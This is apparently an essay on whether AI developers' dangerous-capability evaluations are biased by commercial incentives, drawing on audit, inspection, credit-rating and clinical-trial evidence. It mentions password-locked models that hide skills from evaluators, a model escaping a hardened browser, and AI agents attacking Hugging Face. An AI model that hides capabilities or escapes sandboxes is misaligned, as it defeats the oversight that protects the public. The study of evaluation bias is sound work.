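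The high bar for a positive finding can be reasonably defended, because most tests are short and self-contained, while real work requires keeping track of a large and changing project for weeks. A model can therefore beat experts on a test and still be of limited use to someone trying to build a weapon. For this reason, the companies may have reached the right verdicts but explained them badly. Google DeepMind's hacking results were low enough to support its verdict, and when the company recalculated its model's research score, the model looked more capable. Outsiders cannot check most of the verdicts from the reports, but the reports do not show that the verdicts were wrong.

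### When developers declared a danger

Developers have also reached conclusions that were inconvenient for them. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because, according to Karnofsky, it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The main concern was that the model might help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

Teams across the company had to build the safeguards' filters into Anthropic's products, keep them fast and cheap, and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. But the safeguards were achievable, and Anthropic had been working towards them because its policy set them as a goal. Karnofsky thought the security goals at the next level, by contrast, were nowhere near achievable, and he describes distorted risk assessment only at that level.

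Anthropic accepted the drawbacks of this decision without proof of danger. More than nine months later, after further work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The decision may have been a false alarm, or the evidence may be hard to get.

Bengio and colleagues noted that several other companies added safeguards that year because they could not rule out a similar risk. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and more security. Because it prepared before its models reached the threshold, a later positive finding would have been less disruptive.

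In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, a risk for which it already had filters in place. It concluded that the model did not cross the higher threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In one exercise, general biologists using the model outperformed specialists in plant disease, and graders judged that two days of the teams' output represented 40 to 95 working days. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

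An evaluator swayed by incentives would produce this pattern, with a positive finding where the safeguards already existed and a negative one where more might be required. An unbiased evaluator would also find it, because a model normally crosses the lower of two thresholds first. Anthropic did add new biology filters to Fable 5, the version on general sale, so it accepted part of the burden of a positive finding anyway.

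OpenAI's Astra is the best counterexample to the claim that developers report a danger only when they are ready for it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. Its safeguards were not ready, and it had to pause work. The largest paused training run did not restart until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and that the company had delayed parts of its development and release.

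Several things made this finding easier to reach than most. The evidence was unusually clear. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of building exploits, and during another test it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. Results like these should leave little room for motivated reasoning. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In addition, a finding that a model is exceptionally good at hacking serves as advertising to customers who want to find flaws in their own systems.

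The finding did set OpenAI back, but only temporarily. Its framework had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the company could define them itself. Twenty-five days after the first announcement, it judged its safeguards good enough for a release.

### Why these cases cannot measure the bias

Companies' own evaluations show the dangerous capabilities that developers report, but usually not the ones they miss. Calculating how often developers miss a capability would require knowing how many models had it. If a developer avoided a costly finding by testing lightly, the only record would be a reassuring report.

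Clear-cut cases are especially weak evidence about bias, because biased and unbiased evaluators would both declare that the model is above the threshold. In the earlier calculation, a neutral expert recognised a model one standard deviation above the threshold 84% of the time, and an expert with a bias of 0.425 standard deviations did so 72% of the time. At two standard deviations above, the figures were 98% and 94%.

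A reader who initially gives bias of this size a 50% probability should lower it to 49% after the developer declares a danger in a model two standard deviations above the threshold, or to 46% if the model is one standard deviation above. Declarations like the one about Astra refute the claim that developers never report a capability if it would delay their work, but they provide almost no evidence on whether developers have a moderate tendency to underestimate models near the threshold.

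When a company correctly rules out a dangerous capability, the result is just as hard to interpret. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but the model may have been so far below the threshold that even a poor method would have given the right answer.

### Tests that could measure it

A direct measurement of evaluator bias would keep the model the same and vary what the evaluators believe is at stake, or at least how the evaluation presents it. The easiest version is a survey experiment. A developer could randomly assign its staff to one of two versions of the questionnaire, one with the title and table label that Anthropic used and the other with neutral wording. A second random split could test whether answers change when the lowest option is "<1% chance", as METR suggested, instead of "<50% chance". Interviewers would then follow up with a random sample of participants,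 regardless of their answers.

Sixteen people would be too few for a randomised comparison of the two survey versions. With eight people on each version, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the split were at least as lopsided as five positive answers to none. With about 60 on each, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in positive answers from 10% to 30%. METR recommended neutral wording, finer options and a larger sample, but neither it nor Anthropic describes a randomised comparison. Anthropic's two surveys are only a rough substitute, because the model and the participants changed between them as well as the follow-up.

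Researchers could also check for bias by listing the capabilities a developer has ruled out and recording whether outsiders found them in the same version of the model after release. Only discoveries made with tools that existed at the time of the original test should count, since even an honest evaluator could miss what only later tools can detect. Bias would show up as a higher rate of misses on tests where finding the capability would trigger obligations than on other tests.

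METR made an informal comparison of this kind when it relied on months of public use to judge Opus 4.6. METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 on RE-Bench is another data point. The method suits programming and hacking better than biology, because people who misuse a model to work on a pathogen have no reason to publish their results.

Researchers could also collect scores from many reports and look for bunching, an unusual cluster just on the favourable side of a threshold. Close enough to the threshold, honest results should fall on either side about equally often. At least 15 of 20 such results would have to be on the favourable side before chance became an unlikely explanation. If biased evaluators moved a third of the unfavourable results across the threshold, researchers would detect this with a sample of 20 only about 30% of the time, so they would need many more reports.

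The Opus 4.6 system card alone contains three close results. The model scored 0.79 on a set of tasks related to acquiring influenza virus, against a threshold of 0.80. It solved 47% of a set of hard programming problems, against a threshold of 50%, and scored 0.61 on the second set of research tasks, against a threshold of 0.60. Two results were below the threshold, the favourable side, and one was above it, which does not prove bias or rule it out. On the influenza tasks, Anthropic described the model as being at the threshold and kept the safeguards in place.

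A search for scores bunched near a threshold would miss cases where a developer moved the threshold instead of the score, so researchers would have to record every version of each threshold, such as the old and new limits in the virology trial. The method also doesn't work when a verdict rests on staff impressions instead of scores, as Anthropic's recent verdicts ruling out dangerous capabilities in AI research do.

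Researchers could test for this bias with a password-locked model, like those described earlier, because they already know its hidden skill and can tell whether evaluators miss it. They would give the model to several teams of evaluators and tell a random half of the teams that a positive finding would delay a product. The difference between the two groups' detection rates would measure the effect of the expected delay, and the overall detection rate would measure the evaluation's sensitivity.

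Researchers have used password-locked models to compare elicitation methods. Those experiments can show whether a method works, but not whether people use it less thoroughly when they would rather find nothing. If having a stake in the result raised the miss rate from 16% to 28%, researchers would need about 185 separate evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could more easily measure how many hours each team worked, or how many set-ups it tried, before giving up. A developer could also put a password-locked model into its normal testing queue without telling the evaluators, though a planted skill may be easier to find than one a model acquired in ordinary training.

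In a blind re-evaluation, a second group of graders would score the same transcripts without knowing which company built the model, where the threshold lay or what the first group had decided. This would need no special model. If researchers also told a random half of the graders that a high score would delay a release, they would need about 90 graders in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a shift in scores of 0.425 standard deviations.

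Outside organisations already repeat some of the developers' work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent a week testing Opus 4.6 for its ability to help biologists. The test was not blind, because the testers knew whose model they had. Even blind grading would cover only the last stage of an evaluation. If the original testers had withheld a useful tool or stopped after a week, the graders would be scoring transcripts in which the capability never appeared.

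## Evidence from auditors, inspectors and rating agencies

In other industries, economists have measured how much testers' results change when the testers no longer depend on the company they test. Nobody has yet done this for AI evaluation. The best evidence comes from India, where researchers and a state regulator changed the incentives of some pollution auditors but not others.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

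In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, around the two largest cities in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visited in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

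Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have technical degrees and get a new certificate every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor for filing inaccurate reports, but it thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave most of them only a cursory review.

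A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants reported paying an average of 24,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded from the low fees that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

To find the true pollution levels, the researchers hired engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements in the same places with the same methods. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 41% of plants within the limit and 19% in that range.

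Bunching of this kind can occur without misreporting if plants clean up just enough to comply, or if the regulator sets a limit that they can narrowly meet. In either case the colleges' measurements would have bunched below the limit too, and they did not. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who wants to please a client has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so some auditors probably wrote down a number just under the limit without measuring anything.

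### The reform

The researchers randomly chose 233 of the plants for a reformed system that lasted two years. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse. They paid the auditors from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. The auditors knew their readings might be rechecked, but not when.

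In the second year, the researchers added pay for accuracy. They ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges took measurements at plants in both groups.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
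|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some bunching remained. The sample of ordinary plants was not fully random, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked in the reformed system. In a typical year, about 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit.

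About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

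The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports mainly changed the behaviour of plants that expected a serious penalty.

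### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed system got random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the rechecks together. Duflo and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test each part separately, and they expected that some would not work alone. Auditors known for leniency would still win business if plants could choose them, even with rechecks. Without rechecks, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings.

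The evidence on accuracy pay is somewhat better because the pay started a year later. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling as the plants became cleaner, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began, while reports in the other group stayed flat. This suggests that accuracy pay made the auditors more honest, provided nothing else changed for the reformed group at the same time.

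The design rules out the explanation that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms' readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reformed rules. Comparing their readings directly with the colleges' measurements gave an estimate in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to be conclusive.

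A firm that reports accurately for one plant and falsely for another probably knows what it is doing, so the Gujarat experiment is mainly evidence about deliberate misreporting and skipped work. It is weaker evidence about sincere evaluators, such as the paid advisers in the laboratory experiments, who favoured their side even in private. Gujarat's auditors also spent only about three days a year at each plant, so they had less time to adopt a client's outlook than an AI company's own staff do.

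Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They warned that the effects might fade over a longer period, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Competition among vehicle inspectors

Gujarat's plants could punish a strict auditor by hiring another. If this threat influences results, testers should be more lenient where customers have more alternatives. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues looked for this pattern in 28 million vehicle emissions tests carried out at 11,423 private stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010 (*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013).

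The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on it. Most earned much more from servicing and repairs than from testing, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year. The researchers compared pass rates at stations with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, adjusting for the neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage.

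Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. That is a small change, but because 93% of cars passed anyway, it means that each one let through roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed. The first competitor seemed to matter about three times as much as the average one. Bennett and colleagues estimated that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had had a nearby competitor.

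Several comparisons suggest that the stations were cheating to keep customers. The number of nearby competitors made no difference at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, or for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switched. It had little effect for cars built from 2001 onwards, which were tested under rules that made it harder to pass a car by erasing its stored fault codes. New stations, which still had to win customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones. However, stations choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledged that they could not definitively establish cause and effect.

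Competition is probably only a small part of the problem. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research which estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of cars that should have failed, though most of that research covered an older test that was easier to manipulate. A station with no rival nearby can still lose customers to a station a few miles away.

Stricter standards do not necessarily help if testers can manipulate the result. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that the number of vehicles dropped sharply just above the legal emissions limit. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the vehicles that should have become at risk of failing passed immediately.

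### Bond ratings when the issuer pays

Vehicle inspectors follow a fixed procedure, but credit rating agencies must judge whether a borrower will repay its debts years from now. Until the early 1970s, investors paid the agencies for their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap to estimate how the change affected S&P's ratings.

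One study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bond quality could not explain the rise, because S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's ratings of the same bonds.

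S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. According to Jiang and colleagues, this reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the typical issuer $51,000 a year. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees, or whose issuers had weaker credit and so more to gain from a better rating.

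Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that issuer-paid agencies became better at predicting defaults, and predicted them sooner, compared with investor-paid agencies. More optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies also predicted higher profits. On this account, a contract with the issuer gave the agency private information, and some of S&P's earlier ratings had been too low because it lacked that information.

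Both effects could have occurred at once. Private information would probably matter most for companies with weak credit, so it could explain part of the pattern Jiang and colleagues found. It less easily explains why ratings would rise only where fees were high. AI evaluators face the same trade-off between independence and access. METR, for example, accepted a veto on publication in order to see Anthropic's staff survey.

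Having someone other than the issuer pay for a rating does not guarantee neutrality either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want the extra income from risky bonds but face rules that make low-rated bonds expensive to hold, so they gain from a generous rating, just as the issuer does. An AI evaluator whose funder wants a model released quickly could face similar pressure even if the developer pays it nothing.

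### When raters overrule their own model

Ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) failed the worst. A CDO pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on the income in layers. Losses fall on the bottom layers first, so the top layer can earn an AAA rating, the safest grade, even if the loans themselves are risky. The larger the AAA layer, the more of the CDO its creators can sell as nearly risk-free.

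Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that one leading agency frequently approved a larger AAA layer than its model supported. In an earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009) reported that 84% of the adjustments were upward, and that the AAA layer was on average 12.1% larger than the model implied. The adjustments were largest for the fifth of CDOs with the weakest model results. The model supported an AAA rating for 42.6% of their value, but the agency gave that rating to 69.4%.

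An expert may have good reasons to overrule a model, for example because the model doesn't account for insurance or the manager's experience. Griffin and Tang checked such factors and found that they did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were also later downgraded more severely, the opposite of what one would expect if the agency had been correcting a model that was too conservative.

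The agency also relaxed its own standard. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the CDOs it rated AAA met only its default standard for AA, the next grade down. Once this and the adjustments are taken into account, the average AAA layer had only enough protection for a BBB rating, near the bottom of what investors consider safe.

These results show that the agency's judgement favoured its clients, but they don't isolate the fee as the cause. Griffin and Tang (2011) came closer by comparing two departments within one agency in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* They found that the division that issued ratings made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department, which monitored the same CDOs afterwards and had different financial incentives. Changes in the underlying loans did not explain the gap. CDOs given the most favourable assumptions were more likely to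 be downgraded later.

A second rating gave investors little protection. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, although investors paid extra for the double rating. Each agency adjusted its results upward when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Two evaluators who compete for the same client may therefore copy each other's leniency instead of correcting it.

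People can overrule the test in CDO ratings, as they can in AI evaluations. Anthropic did so when Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of its research tasks. A single override may be justified, so outsiders could learn more from a long series of them. If developers recorded both the verdict implied by the scores and the final verdict, anyone could count how often the two differed and in which direction.

### Reputation, penalties and rotation

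A tester known for false reports may lose its value to clients, since a favourable report is of little use if nobody believes it. This risk should restrain large audit firms and rating agencies in particular, because they have the most future business to lose. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

But most clients there still paid less than the cost of a proper audit, so the reward for accuracy was too weak to keep audits honest. Duflo and colleagues argue that a market with a few large firms gives stronger incentives for good work, but that recent American history shows these incentives are not enough without oversight. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its audits of the energy company Enron. Reputational damage and prosecution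 can destroy a firm, as they did Andersen, but the threat of them did not prevent its audit failures.

Penalties deter false reports only if someone is likely to discover them. Gujarat's auditors could in theory lose their licences, but nobody was remeasuring the pollution. In New York, regulators did check the testing stations, openly and undercover. They revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 in 2010 alone, yet stations facing more competition still tended to be more lenient. A lawsuit over a missed AI capability would likewise require a plaintiff to show that the model had the capability and that a reasonable evaluator would have found it.

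Regulators can also make companies change auditors every few years, so that no auditor depends on one client for long. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation in the early 2000s, but it did not become law. One drawback is that a new financial auditor needs time to learn the client's books and may miss things the old one would have noticed. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest that complex audits may need assignments longer than a year.

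Gujarat's three-year limit already forced plants to rotate auditors before the experiment, yet 29% of readings were still false. Each plant was free to choose its next auditor, so a lenient firm that lost one client could expect to win another. Reporting might have been even worse without rotation, but the result shows that rotation is a weak substitute for taking the choice of auditor away from the client.

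Rotating AI evaluators could have a serious drawback. An evaluator who has tested a developer's last three models knows which tools and prompts work best with them. A newcomer without that experience might report a lower score, giving the developer the same reassuring result as a biased evaluator would.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

The Gujarat experiment depended on a second measurement that everyone could accept as accurate. An engineering college could sample the same pipe ten days later with standard equipment, and the legal limit was a fixed number. Nobody has an equivalent way to measure an AI model's full capability. If a second team gets a higher score, it may have been more honest than the first, been more skilled, or had more time.

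A recheck also exposes a missed capability only if the second team finds it. If the second team detects only half of the capabilities that are present, it will overlook half of the first team's misses, and more if both teams use the same methods. Paying evaluators for agreement, as the researchers did in Gujarat, could then reward two teams for the same shallow search.

Some parts of an AI evaluation are easy to recheck. A second team can rerun an exploit to see if it works, regrade a transcript, or confirm that the reported score matches the logs. These checks would catch an evaluator who invents or hides a result, but not one who never tried the right tool.

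Another difficulty is that an AI evaluator may file too few reports for random rechecks to catch false ones reliably. Suppose that 29% of an auditor's reports are false, and that the regulator rechecks a random fifth of them and always recognises a false one. An auditor who files 45 reports a year has a 93% chance of being caught at least once. An AI evaluator who files only ten has a 45% chance, or 25% if the regulator recognises only half of the false reports it rechecks. But with so few reports, the regulator could recheck all of them, which would raise the chance to 79% even if it still recognised only half of the false ones.

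Random assignment also works best with many interchangeable testers. In the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms were available in the first year and 34 in the second, and more auditors wanted to take part than there was work for. But few organisations can test a frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and some of them specialise in one kind of threat. Even under random assignment, a developer that expects to keep meeting the same three evaluators can reward a lenient one with better access or other work.

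Credit rating is in some ways a closer match, because a handful of agencies serve repeat clients and rely heavily on judgement. But an inflated rating eventually shows up as a default, and with thousands of bonds, researchers have enough defaults to compare agencies. A model that could help someone build a weapon may never be used to build one, so an evaluator could miss the capability and still keep a perfect record.

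## Evidence from clinical trials

A drug company gains if a trial finds no serious harm from its product, much as an AI developer gains if an evaluation finds no dangerous capability. Medical researchers can measure how hoping for a particular result affects the findings by having two people assess the same patient and comparing their assessments.

### Blinding and adverse events

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or a control, such as a placebo or the standard treatment. A blinded assessor then judges how the patients are doing without knowing who is in which group. Even assessors who badly want the treatment to succeed can do this job, because they can't tell which patients to favour. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that if people do know who is in which group, no statistical technique can reliably remove the resulting bias afterwards.

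An adverse event is an unwanted outcome that occurs during or after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. A doctor first describes the event on the patient's case report form. Someone then gives it a standard term, the sponsor's staff count the terms, and the authors choose which counts to put in the journal article. A harm that the doctor recorded correctly can still be lost at any later step. An AI evaluation has similar steps, from the model's full output to a grade, a total score and a sentence in a published report.

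### What unblinded assessors miss

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials with 4,391 patients in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. In 15 of the trials, the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better than the blinded assessors did. On average, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%, with a plausible range of 4% to 57%.

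They did so mainly by overlooking patients whose treatment had failed.

| Group | Failures found by blinded assessors | Failures found by unblinded assessors | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | 35% |
| Control | 686 | 563 | 18% |
| Both | 1,335 | 984 | 26% |

The 18% shortfall in the control group is odd, because assessors who hoped the new treatment would succeed had no reason to undercount failures there. They may have been optimistic about all the patients. Some also examined patients in person, while the blinded assessors worked from photographs, which could have affected what they saw. If the same 18% shortfall applied to the treated patients, the unblinded assessors would have found about 533 failures among them. They found 421, which is 21% fewer, and that 21% is a better estimate of how much knowing the treatment affected their judgement.

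In the typical trial, reclassifying just 3% of patients would have removed the bias. In one trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment, reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have been enough. An AI evaluator could likewise turn a score of 62 out of 100 into 59, below a threshold of 60, by changing three grades. Another evaluator who checked the grading and agreed with the other 97 grades might well call it reliable.

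*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) did the same for outcomes that assessors rate on a scale, such as the severity of Parkinson's disease. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. This made the benefit look 68% larger, though the plausible range runs from 14% to 230%.

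These results allow a rough check on the earlier example of a biased expert, which assumed a shift of 0.425 standard deviations. That shift was measured in standard deviations of experts' estimates of a single case, whereas the 0.23 is in standard deviations of scores across patients. In the seven trials with the necessary data, the typical correlation between blinded and unblinded scores was 0.67. If both kinds of assessor were equally error-prone, about a third of the variance in scores came from their errors, and 0.23 converts to about 0.40 on the scale of the earlier example. An expert with that bias would miss a model one standard deviation above the threshold 27% of the time, compared with 16% for a neutral expert. The uncertainty in the 0.23 alone means the biased expert's miss rate could be anywhere from 18% to 38%.

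The evidence that a stake in the outcome caused the bias is weaker. For the 2012 review, two researchers rated how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough guide to how much that person wanted the treatment to work. The more involved assessors were not significantly more biased, although 21 trials are too few to rule out a difference. An assessor who expects a treatment to work but has no stake in the result could make the same errors.

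Comparisons between trials also give weaker results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined four analyses that compared trials with blinded assessors to trials without them, and found practically no difference. Those analyses mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death, which leave little room for judgement. Trials with and without blinding may also differ in other ways. *The impact of blinding on trial results* treats comparisons within the same trial as more reliable, and these suggest that unblinded assessors probably overstate benefits.

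### Sponsors and missing harms

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by other sources. The manufacturer-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

The review could not establish whether sponsored studies are also more likely than other studies to report favourable results on harms. It estimated that they were 37% more likely to do so, but this estimate came from only four papers. The true figure could plausibly range from 36% less likely to almost three times as likely.

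Poor methods do not explain the results on benefits. Manufacturers' studies reported satisfactory blinding more often than other studies, and the reviewers found no difference in other standard signs of bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups. However, the conclusions of manufacturers' studies agreed less often with their own results. A sponsor may also gain an advantage by choosing the dose or the comparison drug, which a checklist of good methods would not reveal. Part of the difference could be innocent, for example if companies are better at picking treatments that work.

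There is much better evidence that publications leave out harms found in trials. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 comparisons of published and unpublished data. Among studies available in both forms, a median of 46% of the published versions had information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. Someone who read only the published versions would have missed a median of 64% of the adverse events.

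Adding the unpublished data seldom reversed a conclusion. In 20 analyses that each pooled several trials, it made 15 of the risk estimates more precise but usually left their direction and statistical significance unchanged. Three increases in risk became statistically significant and one lost significance. Golder and colleagues caution that 20 analyses are a tiny share of the thousands published, and that researchers may be more likely to publish a comparison that shows a large discrepancy.

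Leaving out events can hide a harm even if the same share is missing from each group. Suppose 40 of 4,000 patients on a drug have a heart attack, compared with 20 of 4,000 on a placebo. The drug seems to double the risk, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.4 times. If the authors leave out 64% of the heart attacks in each group, about 14 and 7 remain. The risk still seems to double, but the plausible range is now 0.8 to 5 times, so the authors can truthfully write that they found no statistically significant increase.

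### When researchers hope to find no difference

Scientists usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Many want significant results, and some try one analysis after another until they get one, which is known as P-hacking. An evaluator who wants to find no danger would prefer a nonsignificant result. In *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019) looked for P-hacking towards nonsignificant results, which they call "reverse P-hacking", in experiments on animal behaviour.

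Researchers in that field often assign animals to groups at random and then check that the groups do not differ in traits such as body size, since a difference would weaken the experiment. Chance alone should make 5% of these checks significant. Chuard and colleagues therefore expected at least 12 or 13 of the 250 articles they examined to report a significant difference, but only four did. The true shortfall was probably larger, because many articles reported several checks and an article counted if any one of them was significant.

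Chuard and colleagues then looked for a cluster of results just on the nonsignificant side of the 5% line, which might appear if researchers had removed a few animals at a time until the difference stopped being significant. They found fewer results there than a little further away, and concluded that researchers had most likely left unwelcome checks out of their articles. They estimated that up to 371 other articles had the data for such a check but did not report one.

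They added that, in hindsight, many forms of reverse P-hacking would push a result well past the significance threshold. A search for bunching in AI test scores could fail for the same reason. An evaluator who withholds a powerful tool may lower a score by 20 points instead of two, and one who leaves a test out of the report adds no score to the data.

### Heart attacks in the VIGOR trial

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. Merck's VIGOR trial gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut, but patients taking it had more heart attacks.

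In 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results of a trial comparing rofecoxib with naproxen. The article reported 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group, 4.25 times the risk in the naproxen group. In December 2005 the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, wrote in *Expression of Concern* that the data submitted to them had omitted three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. Including them raises the risk ratio to 5.0, according to the Canadian medical journal *CMAJ*.

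The researchers stopped counting heart events earlier than stomach events, and three heart attacks happened after the heart cut-off date. They therefore counted the drug's main benefit for longer than its most serious harm. An AI developer would create the same imbalance if it kept improving its tools for coding benchmarks until launch day but stopped work on its biological weapons tests a month earlier.

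According to the trade magazine MM+M, Merck replied that it had set the cut-off in advance and that the extra events "did not materially change" the article's conclusions. Merck also said that it had disclosed the extra events to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2000. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's authors, told Pharm Exec that an independent safety board had chosen the cut-off date for the heart data.

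Merck had a point about the numbers, since a ratio of 4.25 was already alarming. The article probably reassured readers less by leaving out three heart attacks than by suggesting that naproxen protects the heart, in which case rofecoxib might be harmless. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 76% of heart attacks, or 80% with the three extra cases included. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. An AI evaluator can likewise report a high score accurately and then explain it away, for instance by suggesting that the model saw the questions in training. The evaluator could test that explanation by using new questions, much as Merck could have tested its own with a placebo group.

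According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, researchers testing a rival drug, celecoxib, reported fewer ulcers after six months of treatment. They did not disclose that they already had the twelve-month data, which showed no advantage.

Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found that it increased heart attacks and strokes. More than 80 million people had taken it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* estimates that the drug may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events, assuming that ordinary users faced the same extra risk as the trial's participants. Doctors and patients could report suspected side effects while the drug was on sale, but such reporting misses over 90% of serious reactions and works especially badly for common conditions such as heart attacks. Misuse of an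 AI model could also be hard to notice if it resembles crime that happens anyway, such as ordinary hacking.

### Suicidal behaviour in Study 329

In Study 329, SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine on 275 adolescents with depression. The 2001 article on the trial implied that the drug was safe and effective for them. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a medical communications company wrote every draft from a summary of SmithKline Beecham's final report, with limited input from the academics named on the article.

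Years later, independent researchers obtained the original case report forms for about 94 participants (34%). *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* describes how they found events labelled with terms such as "mood lability" that they judged to be suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They concluded that the trial had shown paroxetine to be neither effective nor safe.

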